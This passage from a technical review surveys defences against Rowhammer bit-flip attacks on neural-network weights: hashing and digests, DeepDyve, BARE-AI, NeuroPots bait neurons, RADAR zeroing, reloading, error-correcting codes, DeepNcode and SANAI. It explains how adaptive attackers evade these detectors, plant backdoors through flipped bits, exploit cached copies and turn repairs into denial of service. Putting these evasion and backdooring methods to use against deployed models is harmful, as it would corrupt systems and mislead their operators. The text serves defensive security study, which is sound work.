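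These checks never raise a false alarm while the weights and the reference are intact, because the same input always gives the same hash. Detectors based on machine learning don't have this guarantee. WED, an earlier system that trains a classifier on sensitive weights, wrongly flagged 4% to 12% of intact networks in the figures Javaheripi and Koushanfar cite.

### What a match proves

A strong hash over all the weights reveals any change present at the time of the check, as long as the reference hash and the checking code are intact. Changed weights could produce the same hash by chance, but with a 256-bit hash the probability is negligible.

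A digest can miss tampering if it doesn't cover all the weights. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on language models with an added memory table. The attack changes six arrays that connect the table to the rest of the model, but not the table itself, so a digest of the table would still match.

The reference digest must also come from clean weights. If someone tampers with a network before the defender computes the digest, every later check will accept the tampered version. *BadEngram* offers a verifier that compares each file with a list of digests that the publisher has digitally signed, and notes that the verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed its digests.

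RADAR and HASHTAG both keep their references in on-chip memory. Javaheripi and Koushanfar also argue that HASHTAG's secrets would be safe from Rowhammer even if stored elsewhere, because they occupy less than 5 KB, which makes them hard to hit. That argument is weak against an attack like *GPUBreach*, which could replace a small reference in a graphics card's memory as easily as a large one.

### The gap between check and use

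A check cannot detect changes made to the weights after it runs. The *BadEngram* verifier checks files before loading, so it does not cover the copy in memory. The check in *BridgeHammer* does cover that copy, but it runs only once, at deployment.

Repeating the check limits how long a change can go unnoticed. If a computer hashed ResNet-50 once a minute, at 206 milliseconds per hash, checking would take about 0.3% of its time. A flip at a random moment would go unnoticed for 30 seconds on average. At 30 images a second, the network would process about 900 images with damaged weights before the next check. An attacker who knew the schedule could double that number by striking right after a check. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks during operation can get around periodic checks.

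RADAR almost closes the gap by checking weights after the processor fetches them from main memory and before it uses them. The processor then uses the copy it has just checked, which is in on-chip memory that the attacker is assumed unable to alter. HASHTAG computes its hashes in parallel with the network's own calculations. If the hashing and the calculations read the weights from memory separately, a flip between the two reads could affect the answer and go undetected until the next check.

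Yamamoto and Matsuura check data each time a request is about to reuse it. Their check caught all 120 single-bit flips they injected, and it limits a corrupted block to affecting at most one batch of requests instead of every later one. Data can still change undetected in the short gap between the main processor's check and the graphics processor's read. They suggest hashing on the graphics processor to shorten this gap.

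In *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) simulate specialized chips that attach a keyed code to each block of data in off-chip memory and check the code when the block arrives. The key stays on the chip, so an attacker cannot compute a valid code for altered weights. Older designs of this kind, which also encrypt the data, slowed a server chip by 4.3% to 22%, mainly because the chip had to fetch the codes and related records along with the data.

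Xuan and colleagues reduce the slowdown to almost nothing by combining all the codes in a layer into one, which fits on the chip. Combining them with a plain XOR would let an attacker swap two blocks unnoticed, because XOR gives the same result in any order, so they include each block's position in its code. The check finishes later when a code covers more weights. With one code for the whole network, it finishes only after the chip has calculated the answer, so the chip has to hold the answer back until then.

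### What an alarm leaves to be done

Detecting a change does not restore the weights. After HASHTAG finds a mismatch, it is up to the user to reload the network from a clean source. Li and colleagues mention halting the system, downloading a clean copy or switching to a backup, but they consider the delay a problem, so their method, RADAR, sets the weights in the flagged groups to zero and keeps the network running.

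Stopping the network whenever its SHA-256 digest doesn't match gives the attacker another way to do harm. Random bit flips barely affect an 8-bit network, but flipping any single bit changes the digest. Even an attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip can therefore shut the network down with one otherwise harmless flip, and can do so again after each reload.

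## Can tampering be noticed from behavior, or by baiting the attacker?

A hash detects a change to any bit it covers, including the many flips that do no harm. A defender can instead watch the network's behavior, meaning its answers and activations, and respond only when that changes. This works well against attacks that ruin the network but poorly against attacks that affect only a few inputs. A defender can also bait the attacker by making a small group of weights more attractive to the attacker's search, then checking only those weights. In its designers' tests, this method exposed every attack by someone who didn't know exactly where the bait was.

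### DeepDyve: a small network as a checker

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) runs a much smaller network, the checker, beside the main one. Both classify every input. If their answers match, the system accepts that answer. If not, the main network classifies the input again, and the system accepts its second answer even if it still differs from the checker's.

The checker learns to imitate the main network's outputs, including its mistakes, because every disagreement costs a full rerun. In normal operation, the disagreements arise because the checker is a cruder network, so the smallest checker is not the cheapest:

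extra computation = checker's cost ÷ main network's cost + share of inputs on which the two disagree

In one illustration, a checker with 1% of the main network's size and 80% accuracy adds about 21% to the computation. A checker with 5% of the size and 92% accuracy adds 13%, and one with 10% of the size and 94% accuracy adds 16%.

The designers can also make the checker's task easier by merging classes it often confuses, such as cats and dogs, into a single class, "pet". This avoids needless reruns, but the checker can no longer detect a fault that causes cats to be classified as dogs.

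Li, Li and colleagues tested the design on 8-bit networks, using random flips and progressive bit search. The last two columns show how many of the wrong answers caused by the flips led to a disagreement:

| Images | Main network | Extra computation | Noticed, random flips | Noticed, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-34 | 2.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
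| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-152 | 27.4% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | WideResNet-101 | 36.8% | 83.0% | 99.98% |

Chosen flips are easier to notice than random ones because they distort the network more. A simpler detector raises an alarm when an activation goes more than 10% beyond its normal range. On CIFAR-10, it detected only 9.1% of the wrong answers caused by random flips, because most of the wrong activations stayed within that range.

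### Why running the network again does not repair a weight

DeepDyve assumes that the same fault will not occur in two consecutive runs. This is reasonable for a passing fault, such as a voltage disturbance that corrupts one multiplication. Li, Li and colleagues extend the assumption to Rowhammer because an attacker needs several minutes to prepare a flip, while a rerun takes a fraction of a second.

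But the attacker does not have to repeat the attack, because a flipped weight stays in memory and the second run reads the same wrong number as the first. If the damaged network labels a hen as a goose, it will do so again, and the system will accept "goose" even though the checker answered "hen". In a 2026 test by Abumandour and colleagues, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs after an attack but could not restore the outputs.

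The disagreements could still serve as an alarm. On CIFAR-10, an intact main network and its checker disagreed on 8.4% of the images. If an attack reduced the main network to chance accuracy, they would disagree on about 90%, and an operator who kept count would notice immediately. HammerDodger, by Gongye and colleagues, also uses the network's outputs to check whether it is intact, in this case the raw scores for each class. DeepDyve, however, treats each disagreement separately, so after a lasting attack it would process nearly every input twice and still return wrong answers.

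This also weakens one of the paper's security arguments. Li, Li and colleagues say an attacker would have to damage both networks so that they give the same wrong class. They estimate that when random faults make both networks fail, this happens 8.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet. But with a lasting flip, the attacker can ignore the checker, because its answer never overrides the main network's.

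### BARE-AI: statistics from inside the chip

DeepDyve compares only final answers. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose adding counters to an AI chip that summarize the activations of each layer as the network runs. Among other things, the counters record:

- the share of activations at or near zero
- the average, the variance and the sum of squares
- how evenly the values are distributed (entropy) and how heavy the extremes are (kurtosis)
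- how far the activations have drifted from a stored profile of the clean network

A classifier trained on clean and attacked runs uses these statistics to decide whether someone has tampered with the weights. The chip does not need a second copy of the network. The counters, reference statistics and detector take only a few kilobytes, so they fit in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect.

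Rahaman and colleagues tested six image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and ViT-B. The last is a vision transformer, a different type of network from the convolutional ones. They also tested three language models, on which detection accuracy ranged from 74% to 95%. The table gives some of their results, the last three of which are for 32-bit floating-point weights:

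| Flips | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random flip, ResNet-18 and ViT-B | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| 8 random flips, ResNet-18 and ViT-B | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 random flips, ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 3.6% |
| 100 chosen flips, ViT-B | 93.4% | 3.8% |
| Exponent bits | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign bit | 90–93% | 5% |
| Fraction bits | 70–75% | 10–15% |

Flips in fraction bits are hard to detect because they change a weight so little. Flipping the lowest fraction bit alters the weight by at most about one part in eight million, which is harmless and leaves almost nothing to measure. The 91.3% accuracy for a single random flip is therefore surprisingly high. Of the 32 bits in a floating-point weight, 23 are fraction bits, so the figures for the three kinds of bits imply an accuracy of roughly 77% to 81%. It is also odd that 1,000 random flips were harder to detect than eight. The tests may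 have differed in ways that explain this, but the exact percentages should be treated with caution.

The false-alarm rates are a practical problem. In the published procedure, the detector classifies each input separately. At 30 images a second, a rate of 2.9% would produce about 50 false alarms a minute, and on most days there would be no real attack. Raising an alarm only after many suspicious inputs in a row would help, but only if the errors don't share a cause. For example, nightfall changes a camera's pictures and the activations they produce. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of such ordinary changes to future work.

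The chip has not been built. The accuracy figures come from simulating its counters in software on a graphics card, with three machine-learning models voting on the result. The overhead figures come from a chip design with a much smaller detector, trained to imitate the three models. That design would add less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time. No test has shown that the smaller detector is as accurate as the three models. One of the most informative statistics in the software version was the loss, which normally requires the correct answers, and a network in use does not have those.

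The software version still reached at least 93.8% accuracy against attackers who knew which statistics the system monitors and chose flips to keep those statistics steady. This is encouraging, but those attacks also aimed to damage the whole network.

BARE-AI also attempts an approximate repair. In the layers with the most abnormal statistics, it finds weights many standard deviations from the layer's original mean and resets them to that mean. After 15 flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.1%, this raised it to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. The repair worked much less well when an attack reversed the signs of 100 large weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%, and the repair raised it only to 46.9%. If a layer's mean is near zero, a large weight is about as far from it after a sign reversal as before, so the method cannot distinguish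 the damaged large weights from the intact ones. Rahaman and colleagues nonetheless describe the damaged weights as exactly the outliers their method is designed to catch.

### Attacks that leave ordinary behavior alone

A targeted attack can hide from these monitors because the attacker's search includes a penalty for disturbing other inputs. Suppose an attack makes the Tiny-ImageNet classifier mislabel every image from one of its 200 classes, which is 0.5% of images if the classes are equally common. The main network and the checker already disagree on 20.8% of images, so the attack would raise that figure to 21.3% at most. Over 1,000 images, chance typically moves the rate by more than a percentage point. An operator would need many thousands of images to notice the difference, and even then might blame a change in the images themselves.

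A backdoor is even harder to notice because it may cause no symptoms until the attacker presents the trigger. DeepDyve's checker does not contain the backdoor, so it would probably give a different answer from the main network on a triggered image. DeepDyve would then rerun the main network, get the attacker's answer again and accept it.

BARE-AI may do somewhat better than a monitor that sees only final answers, because an attacker can change the activations inside the network while keeping the answers to ordinary inputs the same. However, accuracy dropped by a large amount in every attack for which Rahaman and colleagues report it before and after, so their results give little indication of how well the counters would reveal a backdoor that lowers accuracy by a point or two.

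### NeuroPots: bait for the attacker's search

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) checks the weights themselves, so it does not depend on visible changes in the network's behavior. To avoid checking every weight, it creates honey neurons, whose outgoing weights are unusually tempting targets for an attacker, and checks those weights.

Suppose a neuron sends a signal o to the next layer through a weight w, so that it contributes w × o. The defender multiplies the signal by a factor g and divides the weight by g:

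(w ÷ g) × (g × o) = w × o

The contribution stays the same. But if an attacker then changes the stored weight by d, the contribution becomes

(w ÷ g + d) × (g × o) = w × o + g × d × o

The same flip in an ordinary neuron would add only d × o, so the honey neuron multiplies the flip's effect by g.

For example, take a signal of 0.5, a weight of 0.40 and g = 2, and let an MSB flip lower the weight by 1.28:

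| | Signal | Weight | Contribution | After the flip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neuron | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.88 × 0.5 = −0.44 | −0.64 |
| Honey neuron | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.08 × 1.0 = −1.08 | −1.28 |

The bait affects both steps of progressive bit search. A weight's gradient is proportional to the signal it receives, so doubling the signal doubles the gradient and moves the weight up the ranking. When the search then tries flipping a bit in that weight, the loss tends to rise more than it would for an ordinary weight.

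In 8-bit networks, the change lowers accuracy because the smaller weights have to be rounded again. A stored 5, for example, becomes 2.5, which is not an integer. The loss was 0.1 percentage points on ResNet-20 and 1.9 on MobileNet-V2. This method requires no retraining, but a defender with training data can instead fine-tune the network until the chosen neurons produce larger signals.

Liu and colleagues pick honey neurons at random, usually in ten layers, and leave out neurons that never respond. In convolutional layers, they treat a whole channel as one honey neuron. They keep the factor g between 1.1 and 3, because a larger value would make the honey neurons stand out as the most active in their layers.

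### Finding and replacing the damaged weights

Before deployment, the defender securely stores the sum of the honey weights in each filter and a clean copy of the weights. While the network runs, the program recomputes these sums in the layers that contain honey weights. The chip's ordinary multiplication hardware can do this if the program feeds it a 1 for the honey channel and 0 for all the others. When a sum differs from the stored one, the program copies the clean weights back into that filter, which restores those weights exactly.

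A plain sum has the same weakness as RADAR without its secret mask, since two MSB flips in opposite directions cancel out. The tested attacks were not designed to exploit this. A stronger check would add little overhead because there are so few honey weights.

For ResNet-34, the saved weights take up 99 KB, about 0.5% of the network's size. Checking and repair add 0.69 milliseconds to a run of 13.45 milliseconds, or 5.1%. The added time ranges from 1.1% for MobileNet-V2 to 9.7% for ResNet-20.

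The bait does not catch every flip. In one attack on VGG-16, 10 of 13 flips landed in honey weights. The attack reduced accuracy to 10.65%, and replacing those weights raised it to 90.31%, about a point below its original level. The three flips that remained in the network did little harm because the search had chosen them to add to the damage from earlier ones.

Bait lets a defender check far fewer weights. With bait, Liu and colleagues detected every attack on ResNet-20 by checking 2.8% of its neurons. When they monitored randomly chosen neurons instead, they needed at least half of them to detect more than 90% of attacks.

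The bait also makes the network easier to ruin. The standard attack needed an average of 13 flips to bring the original ResNet-20 down to chance accuracy, but only 4 with the bait in place. For VGG-16, the number fell from 32 to 10. If the check fails or the attacker disables it, the network is more vulnerable than it would be with no defense.

### Attackers who know about the bait

Liu and colleagues tested four attackers who knew how the bait worked but not where it was. The table gives averages over six networks. They counted a repair as successful if it brought accuracy to within three percentage points of the original network's.

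| Attack | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 100% | 90.3% |
| Targeted attack on one class | 100% | 90.0% |
| Standard search, one flip per memory page | 100% | 85.3% |
| Avoids the 2% of bits with the largest gradients | 100% | 76.3% |
| Avoids the 5% most active neurons | 100% | 74.7% |
| Attacks only the 5% most active neurons | 100% | 82.3% |
| Avoids neurons that trial attacks hit repeatedly | 100% | 80.7% |

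Detection is easier than repair because a single flipped honey weight is enough to reveal an attack, while a good repair usually requires catching the most damaging flips. If each flip independently had a 70% chance of hitting a honey weight, an attack with five flips would go undetected only about once in 400 attempts.

The repair figure for targeted attacks is less informative than it looks, because a network could meet the three-point criterion while still making the mistake the attacker wanted. On ImageNet, mislabeling one entire class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

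On ResNet-20, with one flip per page, the attacker needed 5 flips when not avoiding the bait and 17 to 20 when trying to avoid it, only slightly more than the 16 needed on the original network. On MobileNet-V2, three flips were enough in every case.

An attacker who knows exactly which neurons are bait can avoid them. To make this harder, Liu and colleagues add more bait in the most sensitive layers and reverse the trick in other neurons, using a factor below 1 so that flips there do less harm. This raised the number of flips needed on ResNet-20 from 14 to 243, but if all 243 land outside the bait, the check will not detect any of them. Liu and colleagues do not claim to repair the network after such an attack.

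The locations may also be hard to keep secret. If the defender added bait to a public network without retraining it, a white-box attacker could compare the weights with the public copy and find the groups that had shrunk by the same factor. Fine-tuning would make this comparison harder because it can change weights throughout the network.

Attacks that don't use gradients may miss the bait even if they aren't designed to avoid it, and Liu and colleagues say they did not test such attacks. Some newer attacks flip the signs of the largest weights. These are less likely to select honey weights, because dividing by g makes those weights smaller. The defense also doesn't check the high-precision tensors that Abumandour and colleagues target.

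Kummer and colleagues object more generally that NeuroPots cannot detect changes outside the honey neurons, so it cannot certify that a repair has returned the network to its original state. After a repair, the defender still has to measure accuracy on test data, which may not reveal a backdoor or a few leftover flips. In their tests on graph networks, NeuroPots often failed to restore every weight. They also object to using the same factor for every honey neuron, because the resulting rounding errors matter more in some neurons than in others.

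## How can tampered weights be repaired?

Approximate restoration is fast and needs no copy of the network, but it leaves some weights wrong, and some of the attack's effects may remain. Exact restoration needs a clean copy, or extra bits from which a decoder can recover the original values. The operator can then check the result bit by bit. After either kind of repair, an attacker may be able to flip the same bits again.

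### Setting damaged groups to zero

RADAR sets every weight in a flagged group to zero and keeps the network running. This works because most weights are already close to zero, including those the standard attack usually targets. In trial attacks by Li and colleagues on ResNet-18, more than 90% of the flips hit weights with stored values between −32 and 32. Flipping the most significant bit of such a weight changes its stored value by 128, while setting the weight to zero leaves an error of at most 32.

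However, the healthy weights in the group become zero too. Suppose a group holds 5, −3, 12 and −7, and an attacker turns the 5 into −123. Before the repair, there is one error of 128 steps. Afterwards there are four errors, of 5, 3, 12 and 7 steps, which add up to only 27. But in a group of 512 weights, the same repair deletes 511 healthy weights to remove a single bad one, so larger groups lose more accuracy:

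| | Original accuracy | After 10 flips | Repaired, small groups | Repaired, medium groups | Repaired, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (groups of 128, 256, 512) | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% | 64.96% | 60.69% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (groups of 8, 16, 32) | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% | 77.96% | 61.32% |

Ten groups of 512 weights make up only 0.04% of ResNet-18, yet deleting them lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. This is probably because some layers are small and sensitive. The first layer has 9,408 weights, so one group makes up more than 5% of it. Flips that the check misses also remain in the network. Interleaving, which helps the check find more of them, raised accuracy after repair from 57.46% to 60.69% for groups of 512.

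Smaller groups need more signatures. Reducing the group size from 512 to 128 increases the storage for ResNet-18 from 5.6 KB to about 22 KB but improves the repaired accuracy by 5.6 points. Li and colleagues prefer the larger groups, but many defenders would probably accept another 17 KB of secure storage for that gain. The abstract of their paper gives a repaired accuracy above 69%, but none of their detailed results for ResNet-18 are that high.

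An attacker could also use the repair to damage the network. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 19 groups of 512 weights. An attacker who knew the spacing could flip one MSB in each group, causing RADAR to delete the whole layer. Li and colleagues tested attackers who try to avoid detection, but not one who triggers it deliberately. Keeping the spacing secret makes this attack harder, because random flips would often land in groups that RADAR has already deleted.

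### Spreading the damage over neighboring weights

Weight reconstruction, a 2020 method that shares its lead author with RADAR, averages and clips small groups of weights whenever the network runs. This spreads the effect of a bit flip over the whole group, so the method doesn't need to find the damaged weight.

In a simplified example, a group holds the weights 5, 3, 8, 0, 4, 6, 2 and 4, which average 4. No weight may differ from the average by more than 8 steps. The intact weights all meet this condition, so the program leaves them unchanged. If an attacker turns the 5 into −123, the average falls to −12. The program then raises the damaged weight to −20 and lowers the other seven to −4. The largest error is now 25 steps instead of 128, but every weight in the group is slightly wrong.

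Kummer and colleagues count this method as both hardening and repair. It is closer to hardening because it works the same way whether or not there is an attack, raises no alarm and leaves the flipped bit in memory. Zhou and colleagues also criticize weight reconstruction for requiring computationally intensive training or reducing performance.

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) tested the method against a backdoor in a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. The paper's attack searches for the trigger and the bits to flip at the same time, and it used 95 flips against the unprotected network.

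| | Triggered images assigned to the attacker's class | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.46% | about 92% |
| Weight reconstruction, attacker unaware of it | 32.89% | 91.02% |
| Weight reconstruction, attacker plans for it | 94.04% | 89.51% |

The attacker ran the same search on the defended network, so it picked only flips that still worked after the averaging and clipping. Tol and colleagues do not report how many flips this took. This is a problem for any repair that follows a fixed public rule, because an attacker can treat the rule as one more layer of the network and optimize through it. RADAR's zeroing is somewhat better protected because its mask and spacing are secret.

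Even the unaware attacker partly succeeded, because about a third of the triggered images were still assigned to the attacker's class after the repair. An operator who measured only accuracy on normal images might conclude that the repair had worked, since that accuracy was 91.02%, less than two points below the original 92.62%.

### Reloading a clean copy

Replacing all the weights with a clean copy repairs any number of bit flips, including those that create a backdoor, without having to identify which weights changed. An 8-bit ResNet-18 takes up about 11.7 megabytes, so a solid-state disk that reads 500 megabytes a second can reload it in about 23 milliseconds. A small device without a spare copy has to download one, which takes more than nine seconds at 10 megabits a second. Switching to a backup system avoids the interruption but requires more hardware, and the backup should not share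 the memory chip that the attacker is hammering.

A reload can also fail without anyone noticing. Operating systems keep recently used files in main memory so that programs can reopen them quickly. Rowhammer changes this cached copy, but since no program wrote to it, the system still treats it as identical to the file on disk. A restarted program therefore loads the altered weights. Tol and colleagues rely on this in their attack. To repair the network, the operator has to discard the cached copy or restart the machine, so that the weights are read from the disk again.

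Rowhammer does not change the file on disk, so the operator can usually restore the weights from that file. The file is less trustworthy if the attacker has taken over the whole machine, as in *GPUBreach*, or if someone altered the network before the operator saved it. Read-only storage helps against the first problem, while the second requires a digest from the publisher. In either case, the operator should compute the digest of the weights in memory after reloading them, because this also shows whether the system has served the cached copy again.

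### Check bits in positions the weights do not need

Error-correcting codes can restore the original values without a full copy. Ordinary ECC memory stores eight check bits for every 64 data bits. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) describes a way to give convolutional networks the same protection without extra memory.

In two's complement, an eight-bit weight between −64 and 63 needs only seven of its bits, because its two highest bits are always equal. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −7 is 11111001. The method can therefore use the second-highest bit to store something else while the weight is in memory.

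1. The training procedure forces the first seven weights in every block of eight into this small range. The eighth can have any value.
2. The block then contains 7 × 7 + 8 = 57 bits of information and has seven free positions.
3. A standard code computes seven check bits from the 57 data bits, and the encoder writes one into each free position.
4. When the processor reads the block, the ECC circuit corrects up to one flipped bit and detects up to two. It then copies the sign bit of each small weight back into the second-highest position.

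The method needs only minor changes to the existing ECC circuit, but the network must be trained further, which rules the method out for many owners of ready-made networks.

Codes like this one can protect against an attacker who doesn't know about them, although Li and colleagues say that they protect only against random errors. ResNet-18 has about 1.5 million blocks of eight weights, so the 13 bit flips that normally ruin it would almost certainly land in different blocks, and the decoder would correct all of them. An attacker who knows about the code would need at least three flips in one block to have a chance of getting wrong weights past the decoder without an error report.

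Placing three chosen flips so close together is difficult in real memory. Tol and colleagues profiled 128 megabytes of a DDR3 module in which about 34 cells per 4-kilobyte page could flip. They estimated the chance that at least one page there could flip a given set of positions:

| Chosen positions in the same page | Chance of finding a suitable page |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.003% |

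These odds depend on the chip. The most vulnerable DDR4 module tested had about 109 such cells per page, for which the same formula gives about 0.1% for three positions. An attacker can also choose among many combinations of weights, so the odds of finding a usable one are higher. Still, a code that forces an attacker to flip three bits in one small block makes the attack much more than three times as hard.

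### DeepNcode: making each change take more flips

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight, stored as an integer, with a longer bit pattern called a codeword. An 8-bit weight takes up 12 to 14 bits and a 4-bit weight 7 to 9, so the network needs 50% to 125% more memory. The method requires no retraining and doesn't change accuracy.

In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so flipping the highest bit turns 5 into −3. In the shortest DeepNcode version, their codewords are 0101110 and 1010001, which differ in every bit, so the same change takes seven flips. Velčický and colleagues assigned the codewords this way because most attacks change the highest bit. In about 7,500 attacks, flips of that bit accounted for 71.4% of the altered weights in 4-bit networks and 80.4% in 8-bit networks.

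On an 8-bit ResNet-20, encoding the weights raised the average number of bit flips needed for the standard attack from 19 to 223. Velčický and colleagues calculated the higher figure by taking the weight changes from attacks on the ordinary network and counting how many flips those changes would require with the code. They did not run a new search against the encoded network.

An adaptive attacker could choose changes that need fewer bit flips. Turning a 4-bit 0 into −8 takes one flip without the code and seven with it, but turning it into −7 takes only three with the code and does almost as much harm. The code guarantees that any two codewords differ in at least three bits, so three flips per altered weight is the safer assumption.

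DeepNcode detects changes to weights but does not repair them. Its codewords differ from each other by at least three bits, so a decoder could correct a single flip by choosing the nearest codeword. But in the shortest code, every possible pattern is either a codeword or one bit away from one, so a decoder that always corrected would silently turn two flips into a wrong weight. A decoder that only detects errors can detect both one and two flips. Velčický and colleagues use the code only to detect errors and leave the repair to a separate procedure, such as a reload.

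The extra flips give that procedure time to run. At the 0.31 flips per second they cite, an attack that misclassifies one image on a 4-bit ResNet-20 would take an average of about 17 seconds without the code and about two minutes with it. (Their paper gives 1.6 and 11 seconds, apparently because they multiplied by the speed instead of dividing.) Decoding the whole network takes 0.31 milliseconds, so the system can check it many times before such an attack finishes. A much faster attack would leave less time for these checks.

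### SANAI: keyed parity in the less important weights

*SANAI*, published in November 2026, corrects several flips per group and needs neither extra memory nor retraining. It protects the most fragile layers with check bits, also called parity bits, and hides these in layers that tolerate small changes:

1. The program flips random bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. It protects the most fragile layers first.
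2. In each protected layer, a secret key sorts the weights into groups. A code computes parity bits from the three or four highest bits of every weight in a group.
3. The program writes the parity into the low-order bits of the remaining layers, called carriers. The key determines how.
4. When the system loads the weights, it uses the key to recover the parity and correct the protected bits.

The stronger of its two codes corrects up to 12 errors per group but needs 88 parity bits for every 48 protected bits. This limits how much of the network it can cover. Protecting three bits per weight requires 3 × 88 ÷ 48 = 5.5 parity bits, while each carrier weight offers five low-order bits. If a share ρ of the weights is protected, the parity fits only if

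5.5 × ρ ≤ 5 × (1 − ρ)

so ρ can be at most about 48%. With four protected bits per weight, the limit is about 40%.

The designers tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The intact network is about 95.1% accurate. They protected the layers that hold 24.8% of its weights and flipped 6% of the bits in those layers, or about 1.3 million. Accuracy was 95.0% with the repair and 15.0% without it.

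This result assumes that the weights carrying the parity bits stay intact. A group then has 48 exposed bits, of which about three flip on average, far below the limit of 12, so fewer than one group in the whole network should fail. If the parity bits flipped at the same rate, a group would have 136 exposed bits and about eight errors on average, and roughly one group in 15 would exceed the limit.

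The designers also tested a case in which 12% of the bits in the carriers flip as well, and reported 89.3% accuracy. This is surprisingly high, because a group would then contain about 16 errors on average.

At 6%, the advantage over earlier codes of this kind is small. In a test with bursts of errors, SANAI kept 97% of the original accuracy on average over eight combinations of network and dataset. The best earlier code, E3-CODE-H, kept 94%, and the weakest kept 1%. These percentages come from different versions of the networks, so the three-point gap is weak evidence that SANAI is better.

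### How SANAI copes with chosen flips

Bit flips chosen by an attacker are harder to repair than random ones because they cluster in the same sensitive weights. The tests against these attacks used a lighter code, which corrects four errors in a group of 24 weights, and protected 10% of each network. One attack used progressive bit search to flip 500 bits in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. When groups consisted of neighboring weights, 22 groups had too many errors to correct, including one with 14, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. With the secret, keyed grouping, the same flips put at most three errors in any group, and the repair restored accuracy to 94.9%.

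Each group in this test contains more weights than the number of errors the code can correct. SANAI's second guarantee, that it can repair any attack on sign bits even if the key leaks, therefore doesn't apply to these groups, and their protection depends on the key staying secret.

The repair can also succeed in every protected group and still leave the network useless. On the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, SANAI corrected every protected group, but accuracy fell as the attack grew:

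| Flips | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% |
| 100 | 75.4% |
| 250 | 50.6% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

The damage came from flips in the unprotected 90% of the network, and the designers say protecting more of it would help. Two small CIFAR-10 networks also recovered poorly from 500 flips, even with the stronger code. MobileNet-V2 returned to 64.1% accuracy, compared with about 79% originally, and EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10.3%, which is about chance level.

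The tests on image classifiers used progressive bit search, which was not set up to avoid the protected layers. They don't include an attacker who aims every flip at the rest of the network. A test on a small language model did include an attacker who tries to overload individual groups. This attacker knew the layout, which was public and unkeyed, but still needed about 23 times as many flips to do the same damage as on the unprotected model.

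### What each repair needs, and how to tell whether it worked

The methods differ most in what the defender has to keep safe and in how the defender can confirm the result:

| Method | What it needs | How much damage it can handle | Can the defender confirm success without test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR's zeroing | Signatures, mask and spacing in secure storage | Accuracy falls with every deleted group | No |
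| Weight reconstruction | Grouping and clipping limits | No fixed limit, but an informed attacker got around it | No |
| Reloading | Clean copy and trusted digest | Any number of flips | Yes |
| In-place code | Additional training, modified ECC circuit | One flip per eight weights | Yes, with a digest |
| DeepNcode with a reload | Clean copy, intact decoder | Always detects up to two flips per weight | Yes, with a digest |
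| SANAI | Secret key, readable parity | 4 or 12 errors per group, in protected bits only | Only with a digest of the whole network |

A digest of the weights, computed before the attack, lets the defender confirm an exact restoration. If the repaired weights match the digest, every bit has its old value, so any backdoor planted since the digest was computed is gone. An approximate restoration cannot be confirmed this way. Weights that RADAR has set to zero, for example, will never match the digest, however well the network performs, so the defender has to rely on accuracy tests, which can miss a backdoor.

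A decoder's report that a repair succeeded is weaker evidence than a matching digest, because the decoder may "correct" a group to the wrong values if it contains more errors than the code can handle. In SANAI's tests, a hardware decoder with a small code silently miscorrected 44% to 47% of blocks with too many errors. For this reason, SANAI's proposed chip circuit only flags errors and leaves the correction to software.

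A successful SANAI repair can also fail a digest check, because SANAI corrects only the three or four highest bits of each weight and leaves flips in the lower ones. With four protected bits, one remaining flip moves a weight by at most 8 steps instead of 128. That is usually harmless, but the repair is, strictly speaking, approximate. A separate digest of the protected bits would let the defender confirm that part of the repair. Crossfire, the system for graph networks by Kummer and colleagues, tries to find the individual flipped bits and set them back, so that the whole network matches the original.

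### Why a repair may have to be repeated

None of these methods stops the hammering or strengthens the memory cells. In Tol and colleagues' attack, finding the vulnerable cells in 128 megabytes took 94 minutes, but the attacker only has to do this once, because the same cells tend to flip again. Each intended flip then takes about 0.4 seconds, so the ten flips for a backdoor in ResNet-20 take about four seconds. The attacker can repeat them after a reload if the weights land on vulnerable cells again. The attack influences where the system places the weights when it loads them, so a reload can give the attacker another chance.

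Repeated flips can also keep a network offline if the operator stops it at every digest mismatch. If each reload requires a nine-second download and a new flip occurs within 0.4 seconds of each restart, the network is unavailable about 96% of the time. A code that corrects small errors while the network runs avoids most of these interruptions, because a single flip no longer forces a reload.

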